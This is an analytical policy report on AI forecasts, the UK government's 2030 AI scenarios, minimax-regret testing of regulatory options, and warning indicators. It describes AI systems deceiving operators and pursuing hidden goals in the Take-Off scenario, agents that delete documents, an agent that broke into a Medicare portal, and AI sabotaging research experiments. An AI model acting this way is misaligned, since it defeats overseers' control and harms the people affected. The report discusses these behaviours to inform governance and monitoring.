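The House of Lords looked three years ahead in February 2024, so its period ends in two months. The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, from 2023, drew on intelligence assessments. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* picked out its forecast about cyber-attacks. Their main expectations compare with events as follows:

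| Who | Expectation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords | Leaps well beyond the best models of early 2024 are possible | Borne out | Time horizons grew about 27-fold from March 2025 alone |
| Lords | Increasingly capable open models will very probably spread | Borne out | By July 2026 AISI put them four to seven months behind closed models in cyber |
| Lords | An autonomous assistant working across several services might emerge | Borne out | AI agents now do this |
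| Lords | A catastrophe is unlikely within three years but possible | Undecided | None has happened, but three quiet years are weak evidence about a rare event |
| Lords | Fears for human survival are exaggerated | Undecided | Only the worst outcome could have settled this so soon |
| Government | By 2025 AI will amplify existing risks more than it creates new ones | Mostly borne out | Most dangers in AISI's 2025 tests, such as hacking and biological weapons, are older than LLMs |
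| Government | AI will make cyber-attacks faster, more effective and larger by 2025 | Undecided | Models became better at hacking, but that does not show how far AI changed real attacks |

None of these forecasts is plainly wrong, but that is partly because some are too vague to test. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee deserves credit for its prediction about open models, which it called "highly likely" and which could have been proved wrong. But a forecast that something is "possible" is almost impossible to refute, and one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 30%. A minister who accepted every one of these forecasts in 2024 could still have had no idea that models would be doing a day's skilled work by 2026.

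The committee's judgement about human survival may be the one to worry about. The committee used it to argue that ministers should pay more attention to nearer risks, which was reasonable advice in early 2024. Since then, AI has begun to speed up its own development, which was one of the main ways people feared humans might lose control. The committee may still be right, but its confidence is harder to justify now.

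### Forecasts with numbers in them

Forecasters who gave numbers did worse, mostly because their errors could be measured. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

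Some of the evidence comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

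Expert surveys seem to offer an even worse example. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Technical knowledge does not seem to have helped these experts much, which should worry the government because it usually relies on meetings with experts to look ahead.

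*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, has turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts, although many readers thought it wildly aggressive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Both men helped to write the scenario, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd quotes also comes from their project, so people outside the project should check these estimates.

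Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after eighteen months of unusually fast progress, so ministers shouldn't believe forecasters simply because they were the most bullish. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on national income or employment by now, which enthusiasts often get wrong. A regulator who used benchmarks to judge the effect on jobs would have been badly misled.

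The civil service has tried a better method than asking for opinions. In 2020 it launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials give probabilities for future events. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50%" to everything scores 0.25. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. If mathematicians confirm the Navier–Stokes result, that forecast scores (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. One bad score means little, but after fifty questions a department would know whose judgement about AI to trust. Questions such as "Will an open-weight model match GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's cyber ranges by June 2027?" would suit this method because AISI will know the answer.

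### Why a trend can break

Extrapolation assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. The last big break from the trend was upward, when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models in 2024. Even a careful extrapolation from the data at the start of that year would have been wrong by the end of it. Todd was also slow to accept the change, and for some time made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

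A different method could cause another break in the trend. In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute published a report on 15 alternative approaches to AI. A forecast that only extends the curves for LLMs implicitly assumes that none of them will succeed. Most alternatives to a dominant technology do fail, and LLMs have absorbed several improvements that might have become rivals. But if one of the 15 succeeded, perplexity might not apply to it, and it might need too little compute for anyone monitoring data centres to notice. AISI's tests would be less affected by such a change, because they measure what a system does, whatever method it uses.

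Trends can also slow when developers run short of resources. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI made up the difference. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, argues that while reinforcement learning takes a small share of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it very quickly by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share is large, it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post therefore forecast that the time horizon's growth, about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is also equivalent to about tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

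### Faster or slower

The best evidence for faster progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, better models help to build better models sooner, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time would underestimate progress.

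This result changed some expert forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that by the end of 2027 there will be an AI that a company would rather use alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. That is a very large shift to base on one assessment, especially as Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

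People who expect slower progress cite evidence from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's latest results also support the case for slower progress. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research is a similar task, and developers find it harder to train models for it because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer.

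Naam's 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and horizons on real work is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's extrapolated level in about 18 months. At seven months per doubling, they would take about three years. That delay might be just long enough for Parliament to pass a law. Naam replies, in effect, that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the extrapolations, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than they did between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't settle that. AISI could ask OpenAI and Google for the same internal figures every quarter, and by the end of 2027 it would know whether the gap was closing.

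## How the official AI scenarios are built

By the end of 2027 AISI could know whether models' performance in real jobs is catching up with their test scores, but ministers will have to make some decisions before then. The government uses scenarios to prepare for more than one answer. A scenario writer supposes that something has happened and works out what else would then be true, so that officials can check whether their plans would still work. This differs from forecasting, which means estimating how likely something is, because events can prove a forecast wrong.

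GO-Science has written two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It developed the first in 2023 but did not publish it in full until April 2025. The current set is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June. AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology helped to produce it. The Prime Minister broke up that department a month after publication.

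### Why officials use scenarios

Experts disagree about AI so widely that a single forecast can be useless for planning. For *Future risks of frontier AI*, an October 2023 paper from the Government Office for Science, officials asked experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, might first arrive. The answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The paper also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Extrapolating from past progress leaves out what people might achieve by combining several AI systems, how laws and organisations might respond, and whether the public will accept the results.

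In 2026 the Government Office for Science went further, arguing that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This claim is too strong for AI capabilities, because AISI's tests reduce uncertainty about them every few months. It is more convincing for human reactions, because nobody can measure in 2026 how British voters would respond to mass unemployment in 2029.

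### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The method dates from 2023, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains it most fully. Officials consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. They listed 27 important and uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties". For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Taking one outcome from each uncertainty gives 32 possible combinations.

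They then looked for contradictions using morphological analysis, a method for working out which settings of several related factors could occur together. They compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all. If two outcomes could not plausibly coexist, they removed every combination containing both, so one such pair eliminated eight of the 32. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely.

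For the 2026 set, GO-Science rewrote the evidence but kept most of the framework. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different matter from what AI does to their jobs. That made six critical uncertainties, each with a score from 1 to 5:

| Critical uncertainty | What it covers | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How fast AI improves, where it matches people, and whether compute, data or algorithms hold it back | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI beats experts at nearly all mental tasks |
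| Distribution and model access | How many companies and countries compete at the frontier, what AI costs, and how far open-weight models trail closed ones | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier | Many compete, and open-weight models are about as good as closed ones |
| Security | Whether AI stays under control and acts as intended, and how well malicious people can exploit it | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and failures and misuse are rarer and milder |
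| Adoption | How widely people and firms use AI, how much autonomy they give it and whether they trust it | Regular use, mainly for certain tasks and sectors, within tight limits | AI runs through the economy and daily life with great autonomy |
| Labour displacement | Whether AI helps workers or replaces them | AI mostly helps workers, and many new roles appear | AI mostly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
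| Global cooperation | How far countries cooperate on AI, and whether rivalry over it worsens conflict | Rivalry brings conflict and disrupts supply chains | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

A high score is good on security but bad on jobs, so adding up a scenario's scores would be meaningless. The scale is also relative to the present, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in early 2026.

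GO-Science set out in Annex B how the uncertainties tend to affect one another, to keep the combinations coherent. Faster progress usually lowers security, because safety work lags behind, and concentrates power in the few companies that can afford it. Better security encourages adoption. These tendencies have exceptions, and one scenario relies on an exception in which dangerous incidents frighten governments into cooperating. Workshop participants and peer reviewers then tested the finished narratives.

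Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the Government Office for Science describes no new elimination round or vote to narrow them down. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of old ones. Twelve departments and AISI took part in the workshops, and 16 outside experts gave advice or reviewed the work. Only two of the experts came from companies that develop AI, Google DeepMind and IBM, which limits the risk of regulatory capture. Strangely, no sector regulator is listed among the workshop participants or the experts, even though regulators would have to work under many of the policies that officials test against these scenarios.

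### Three speeds of progress

Capability shapes the set more than any other uncertainty. Annex A describes three trajectories for it:

- If progress slows, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and completes software tasks that would take an expert days, but it has few new ideas and still needs occasional human help.
- If progress continues, AI matches the average person at most mental tasks, can do most of what a remote worker does, and completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer.
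- If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and automated research lets each generation of models speed up work on the next.

GO-Science defined all three in relation to "current trends", but gave two incompatible versions of the trend. Its introduction cites METR's finding that the time horizon grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase in 23 months implies a doubling time of about three months (23 / log2(180)), but Annex B puts it at about seven months.

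The difference is very large over four years, and even the slower rate is hard to reconcile with the middle trajectory. At seven months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach about 1,260 hours by January 2030, roughly eight months of full-time work. "A month or longer" technically covers that, but few readers would take it to mean eight months. GO-Science warns that time horizons do not measure messier kinds of work and says it did not simply extrapolate them. That is sensible, but officials are still left unsure how fast "continued" progress is.

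### The five scenarios

The scores below come from the headings of the scenarios themselves. Annex C gives Slow Burn 2 for access, where its heading gives 3.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
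| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because compute and specialised training data run short. A fall in the AI market cuts investment but does not cause a recession. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and job losses mostly affect junior staff.

In *Open Frontier*, AI is equally capable, but conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips and businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models. Chinese models become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminals get the same models as everyone else, attackers usually outpace defenders, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

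In *Augmented Growth*, AI could do most remote work, but law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and wages grow as they did in the 2000s. Allied governments have agreed on safety standards but find it hard to check who is complying.

*Transformation Economy* starts from the same capability, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and British firms use those companies' models to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profit goes abroad.

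From 2029 onwards in *Take-Off*, AI surpasses human experts. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical infrastructure. A partnership between the American government and its leading companies decides who may use the best models. Economic growth matches the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

The best feature of this design is that it holds AI capability constant within two pairs of scenarios. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so the difference between stable employment and mass unemployment must come from other factors, such as who owns the models and how firms choose to use them. A minister therefore could not tell from AISI's test results alone which of these two futures was developing.

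### What changed from the first set

Annex C matches the new scenarios with their closest predecessors. Slow Burn was "AI Disappoints", a name GO-Science dropped because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Open Frontier was "AI 'Wild West'", with capability lowered from 3 to 1. Transformation Economy was "AI Disrupts the Workforce", with adoption raised from 3 to 5 because many firms must use AI before jobs disappear on a large scale. Take-Off was "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", with security lowered from 4 to 1. GO-Science also added Augmented Growth, which makes the set less gloomy.

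To make room for it, GO-Science merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off, saying that the two overlapped. Both covered AI that pursues the wrong goals, but the older scenario was mainly about open-source developers releasing extremely capable agents to everyone, including terrorists. It scored 5 for both capability and access. No scenario in the 2026 set combines very capable AI with open access, although open-weight models have been catching up in cyber capabilities.

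The old scenario also combined a capability score of 5 with an adoption score of only 2, and none of the new scenarios does. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI might spread slowly, but it generally assumes the opposite in its scenarios. Yet by its own account, the UK in 2026 has highly capable AI that only about one firm in four uses, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees use it. A scenario in which that gap persisted until 2030 would be useful, because a regulator would face dangerous models without the economic growth to fund its response.

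#### The cost of publishing late

GO-Science summarised its first scenarios in October 2023 and promised the full report "shortly". The report is dated January 2024, but Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* gives its publication date as 28 April 2025, 15 months later. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, was much quicker with a similar project. It stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025 and published them that July in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

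Officials may have seen the full report before publication, but GO-Science had also written it for businesses and local authorities. The delay most reduced the usefulness of the lists of "key turning points in 2025" that accompanied the scenarios. In the "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, authoritarian states began selling capable, competitively priced AI around the world in 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival to Western models. GO-Science's warning was correct, but it was published three months after that release.

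"AI Disappoints" described an investment bust in 2025 that caused a brief financial crisis, but according to GO-Science's later figures, outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year. Readers who had the full list in early 2024 could have used these signs to judge where AI was heading. The 2026 set has no such list, and the earliest dated event in any of its narratives is in 2028. It will therefore take longer to go out of date than its predecessor, but nobody can use it in December 2026 to tell which scenario is unfolding.

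### The scenarios against the events of 2026

Several of the scenarios' assumptions already look dated, although six months of events cannot refute a story about 2030. The weakest is the lowest capability setting, at which AI "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", since AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. By November, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, so models had reached the "days" in the slow trajectory about three years early. That estimate is for tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, which is less reliable than GO-Science probably had in mind. Even so, progress on such tasks would now have to almost stop for Slow Burn to describe 2030.

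The middle trajectory may also arrive early. A month of work is about 160 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that level in late summer 2027 at METR's latest rate, or in spring 2028 at the old rate of seven months per doubling. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human research teams by the end of 2027, which would bring something like Take-Off forward by more than a year. That forecast rests largely on one assessment, so it is better evidence that 2029 is too late to start preparing than that the 2027 date is correct.

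Both slow scenarios also depend on a shortage of compute. Anthropic has since attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which suggests that a shortage might slow progress less than GO-Science assumed. It would still slow progress somewhat, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

In Transformation Economy, open-weight models trail the frontier by about 18 months. AISI's July estimate of the gap for cyber was four to seven months, and the gap had been narrowing. It could widen again if companies stopped releasing their weights, as happens in Take-Off, but officials should not rely on that happening.

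A serious security failure happened sooner than the milder scenarios allow. On 19 June, four days after GO-Science published the scenarios, OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. In Slow Burn, agents surprise their operators by, for example, deleting emails and documents. The incident fits better in Augmented Growth, where real accidents eventually lead to much better safety, though this one may not.

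Finally, the scenarios with high adoption assume that Britain keeps its access to the leading models. In September, AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days, though British firms could still use released ones. Take-Off is the only scenario in which the US government routinely makes its allies wait for the best systems, but ministers have now briefly faced such a wait with AI far less capable than that scenario describes.

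### Leaving the government out

Neither set includes new policies from the British government. If a scenario already contained a licensing scheme for AI developers, for example, officials could not use it to find out what licensing would achieve. The Government Office for Science also left any largely favourable future out of the first set, because most of its experts thought that reaching one would require government action.

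Assuming that the government does nothing makes the scenarios less realistic. GO-Science itself called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. A government faced with recession-level unemployment would spend money, change taxes or restrict redundancies, and companies would anticipate this. The Transformation Economy scenario therefore doesn't describe what Britain would actually be like. A policy can also easily look good when compared with doing nothing, so officials learn more by comparing several policies with one another.

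The scenarios' bleakness also affects how readers respond to them. In 2023 researchers showed the first set of scenarios to 32 members of the public, and reminded them throughout that the scenarios looked bleak because they left out new regulation. Participants still preferred "AI Disappoints", in which the technology largely fails. "The others were more gloomy," one of them explained. GO-Science accepted that its design had probably made risks easier for participants to imagine than benefits.

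Augmented Growth corrects this imbalance but does not fully follow the rule. Its safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that Britain belongs to, so the British government must have helped to agree them. An official testing a proposal for international standards against this scenario would find that the standards already existed.

### Leaving the probabilities out

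GO-Science also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. One objection is that this lets readers choose the scenario that suits them. For example, a department that wants to cut staff can plan for Augmented Growth, and one that dislikes regulation can plan for Slow Burn.

The 2026 report describes how the Department of Health and Social Care chose among the scenarios when adapting them for the health and care system. The department treated highly capable AI as a certainty and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It argued that its question was how the system would use advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. That was a reasonable argument, and events since June support the choice. But leaving out the two slow scenarios in effect gave them a probability of zero, and a health service that planned on that basis could buy systems that never work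 as well as promised.

The scenarios also imply probabilities, although GO-Science assigns none. Two of the five describe a slowdown, so anyone who treats all five as equally likely is unintentionally assuming a 40% chance of one. In its key findings, GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier. This makes Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies compete there, less likely than the rest, but GO-Science leaves readers to work that out.

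There are good reasons not to assign each scenario a probability. The scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix them, so their probabilities could not sensibly add up to 100%. Any scenario this detailed is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Probabilities might encourage departments to prepare only for the most likely scenario, when their priority should be to rehearse the unlikely ones that would do the most harm.

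These reasons apply much less to the three capability trajectories, which are simpler and hardly overlap. Officials could leave the stories without probabilities and use Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's forecasting platform, to estimate the chances of a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off every few months. If the estimate for a slowdown fell from 30% to 10% in a year, departments that had planned around Slow Burn would have to explain why they had done so.

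## Testing regulatory options and setting warning indicators

Scenarios help a regulator only once someone tests a real policy against them. Chapter 4 of *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), lists questions for officials to ask about each scenario: how they would meet their objectives in it, what they would have to measure to know it was approaching, and where their plan would fail. They should also consider which future would be best for Britain, how people in other countries would see that future, and whether their proposal makes it more likely. GO-Science does not say what to measure, so each department has to choose its own warning signs.

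### Setting options against scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they try a policy in all five scenarios to see where it works and what they would have to change. In the third exercise, they imagine a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. GO-Science gives the example of an agreed set of checks for AI systems, which would fail if nobody could test a general-purpose system for all its uses. Anyone proposing compulsory testing should start by considering that failure.

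GO-Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) is a blank grid with policy options down the side and scenarios along the top. Officials mark each square "robust", "modify" or "will not work", then look for options that hold up in most scenarios. This is quick, and it makes people say where their preferred policy would fail. But the result depends on who fills in the grid. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends the same exercise and warns of confirmation bias. A team that has spent a year on a policy will probably mark it "robust", so its critics should fill in a grid too.

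The labels also don't show how much better one option is than another. For that, officials need scores.

### A worked example

Suppose ministers are choosing between three ways to get frontier models tested. Under voluntary testing, AISI would continue to rely on agreements with developers. A statutory testing duty would require developers to let AISI test a model before offering it in Britain. With standby powers, Parliament would pass the same duty now, but ministers could bring it into force only when a warning indicator reached an agreed level.

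The scores below are invented to show the method. They run from 0 (very bad for Britain) to 10 (very good), and the number in brackets is the option's regret.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 8 (0) | 2 (2) | 6 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (6) | 6 |
| Statutory duty | 5 (3) | 4 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 |
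| Standby powers | 7 (1) | 3 (1) | 7 (1) | 5 (1) | 5 (2) | 2 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, the duty takes time and money and prevents little harm. In Open Frontier, every option does badly because foreign developers of open-weight models can ignore British law. In Take-Off, companies have little reason to cooperate voluntarily, and standby powers do less good than the duty because ministers take time to activate them.

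Regret is the best attainable value in a scenario minus the option's value:

regret = best value in the scenario − value of the option

In Take-Off, the best option scores 7 and voluntary testing scores 1, so voluntary testing has a regret of 6. A cautious minister would choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is standby powers. This rule is called minimax regret, or "least worst regret". National Grid has used it to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022).

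Public bodies like the rule because it needs no probabilities and follows a clear procedure, which protects them from accusations of favouritism. It is also more sensible than choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that approach, if one scenario is terrible whatever the government does, the choice would depend entirely on that scenario, even when the options hardly differ in it.

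#### How the answer can change

The regret rule's result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. The health department dropped both slow scenarios from its own exercise. If ministers did the same here, the statutory duty would have zero regret in every remaining scenario, and the rule would favour it by a wide margin.

Adding an option that ministers would never choose can also change which option wins. Suppose someone adds a complete ban on new frontier models, which scores 10 in Take-Off, 0 in Slow Burn and 2 everywhere else. Its largest regret is 8, so ministers would reject it. But it raises the best value in Take-Off to 10, which increases the largest regret of standby powers to 5 and leaves that of the duty at 3, so the duty now wins. Anderson and Zachary prove that decision rules based on regret generally have this flaw unless they amount to minimising expected cost, and point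 out that it lets interested parties manipulate the result. A lobbyist, for example, could change the government's choice by getting an extreme proposal onto the list.

Another objection is that the rule gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), which criticises National Grid's practice, argues that deliberately refusing to attach probabilities to scenarios is not a sound basis for a decision. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which no set of probabilities would justify the regret rule's choice.

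With probabilities, officials can multiply each score by the chance of its scenario and add up the results. If all five scenarios are equally likely, voluntary testing has an expected value of 4.0, standby powers 5.4 and the statutory duty 6.0, so the duty wins. If the four other scenarios share the remaining probability equally, the best option depends on the chance of Slow Burn:

- below about 38%, the statutory duty is best;
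- between 38% and 67%, standby powers are best;
- above 67%, voluntary testing is best.

Ministers don't need precise probabilities to use this. With these scores, the duty is best whenever Slow Burn has less than a one-in-three chance, however the remaining probability is divided among the other scenarios. With real scores, officials could look for the probability the decision depends on and ask the civil service's forecasters to estimate only that one. They would then not have to assign a probability to every scenario, which GO-Science had good reasons to refuse to do.

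#### Preparing before the choice is settled

Some preparations are worthwhile under almost any rule for setting priorities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what a government would need to be able to do in 28 imagined AI crises. It compares several decision rules, including one that counts only measures with no substitute and one based only on the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries rank near the top under almost all of them. The exception is a rule that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, the ability to mobilise institutions qualifies in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for the ability to contain a model already in use.

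The ranking is weak evidence, because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The finding that a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis is more useful, though it comes from the same small sample. A government would have to prepare the other 12 beforehand, which takes time, so it also needs to know when to start.

### What makes a good warning indicator

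A warning indicator is a measurable sign, agreed in advance, that a particular danger is approaching. A trigger is the level of that indicator at which an agreed action follows. Flood planners have used both for years, because they have to decide when to raise a dyke without knowing how fast the sea will rise. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, which comes from Dutch work on flooding, judges an indicator by whether it is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can use it. Indicators for AI also need to be hard for developers to manipulate, because a company might try to stay below the trigger to protect its interests.

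The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defined the main factors in its AI scenarios with unusual precision, and its definitions show how hard it is to meet all these requirements. CFG counts AI research as automated when AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, which would be a good indicator if developers shared the data. It counts open-weight models as powerful once someone releases one trained with more than 10^27 operations. That threshold is easy to measure but probably too high, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that. CFG counts safeguards as inadequate if they fail to prevent misuse that causes, for example, more than a million deaths, which is workable in a scenario but far too late for a warning.

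Better candidates already exist for four of the dangers that AISI and others study:

| Danger | Candidate indicator | Recent reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Success on a hardened cyber range without human help | Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run (December 2026) | Already at its ceiling, on a range with no human defenders |
| Biological weapons | Novices' success at safe laboratory tasks with a model, compared with the internet alone | A 2025 trial found less help than expected | Trials are slow, and better models arrive before the results |
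| Automated AI research | How many times faster a developer's research goes with AI | Just under 2 at Anthropic (August 2026) | The developer holds the data |
| Open-weight spread | Months by which the best open model trails closed ones in cyber | Four to seven (July 2026) | Covers only one danger |

If a closed model becomes dangerous today and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model after that delay. Parliament would struggle to pass a law in that time, so the trigger for action on open-weight models has to be a test result from a closed model.

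For automated research, a single number is easy to misread. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and recommend using several together. If a company lets AI make more of its important research decisions, that may only mean that the AI has become reliable. If defects in the AI's work are rising at the same time, the company may be losing control of its own research. Chan and colleagues think governments should set up confidential reporting, and name four promising measures to collect:

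- how far companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions;
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments;
- how companies divide their compute between activities;
- what share of research spending goes on compute.

The last two come from records that companies keep anyway, so they would be cheap to report and fairly hard to fake.

#### Making indicators hard to game

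Banking regulators have long dealt with firms that manipulate risk measures. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, so it gains by choosing assumptions that make its assets look safe. Regulators responded by requiring the bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would disclose both their own score and a standard one, and outside auditors could check how the developers reached both scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

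Mehta's main indicator shows how easily a loophole can appear. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero. Mehta noticed this and set a minimum for reach. The Medicare incident suggests the minimum should not be small, because OpenAI's agent was running internally when it broke into the Australian portal.

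Some triggers don't depend on benchmark scores. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that require immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. A theft of weights is harder for a company to dispute than a benchmark result, which it can argue about for months.

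The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing safety measures on capabilities, but labour-market policy on observed effects such as lost jobs and lower wages. Waiting for observed effects is sensible as long as disruption takes years, since ministers then have time to adjust. It would work less well in the Take-Off scenario, where job losses are large and sudden.

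### How early a trigger has to be

A government that waits until an indicator reaches the level of concern will act too late, because the indicator keeps rising while Parliament debates. If the indicator doubles every *d* months and action takes *L* months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the action takes effect. The trigger must therefore sit at:

level of concern / 2^(*L*/*d*)

If a new law takes 18 months and the doubling time is four months, the divisor is 2^4.5, or about 22.6. The trigger has to sit at about one twenty-third of the level of concern. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, as a percentage of the level of concern:

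| Time needed to act | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (a new law) | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| 2 months (switching on standby powers) | 68% | 71% | 82% |

The strongest argument for standby powers is that they let ministers wait for much better evidence. Ministers who can act in two months can wait until the indicator is fairly close to the level that worries them. Without such powers, they have to start legislating while the danger still looks remote.

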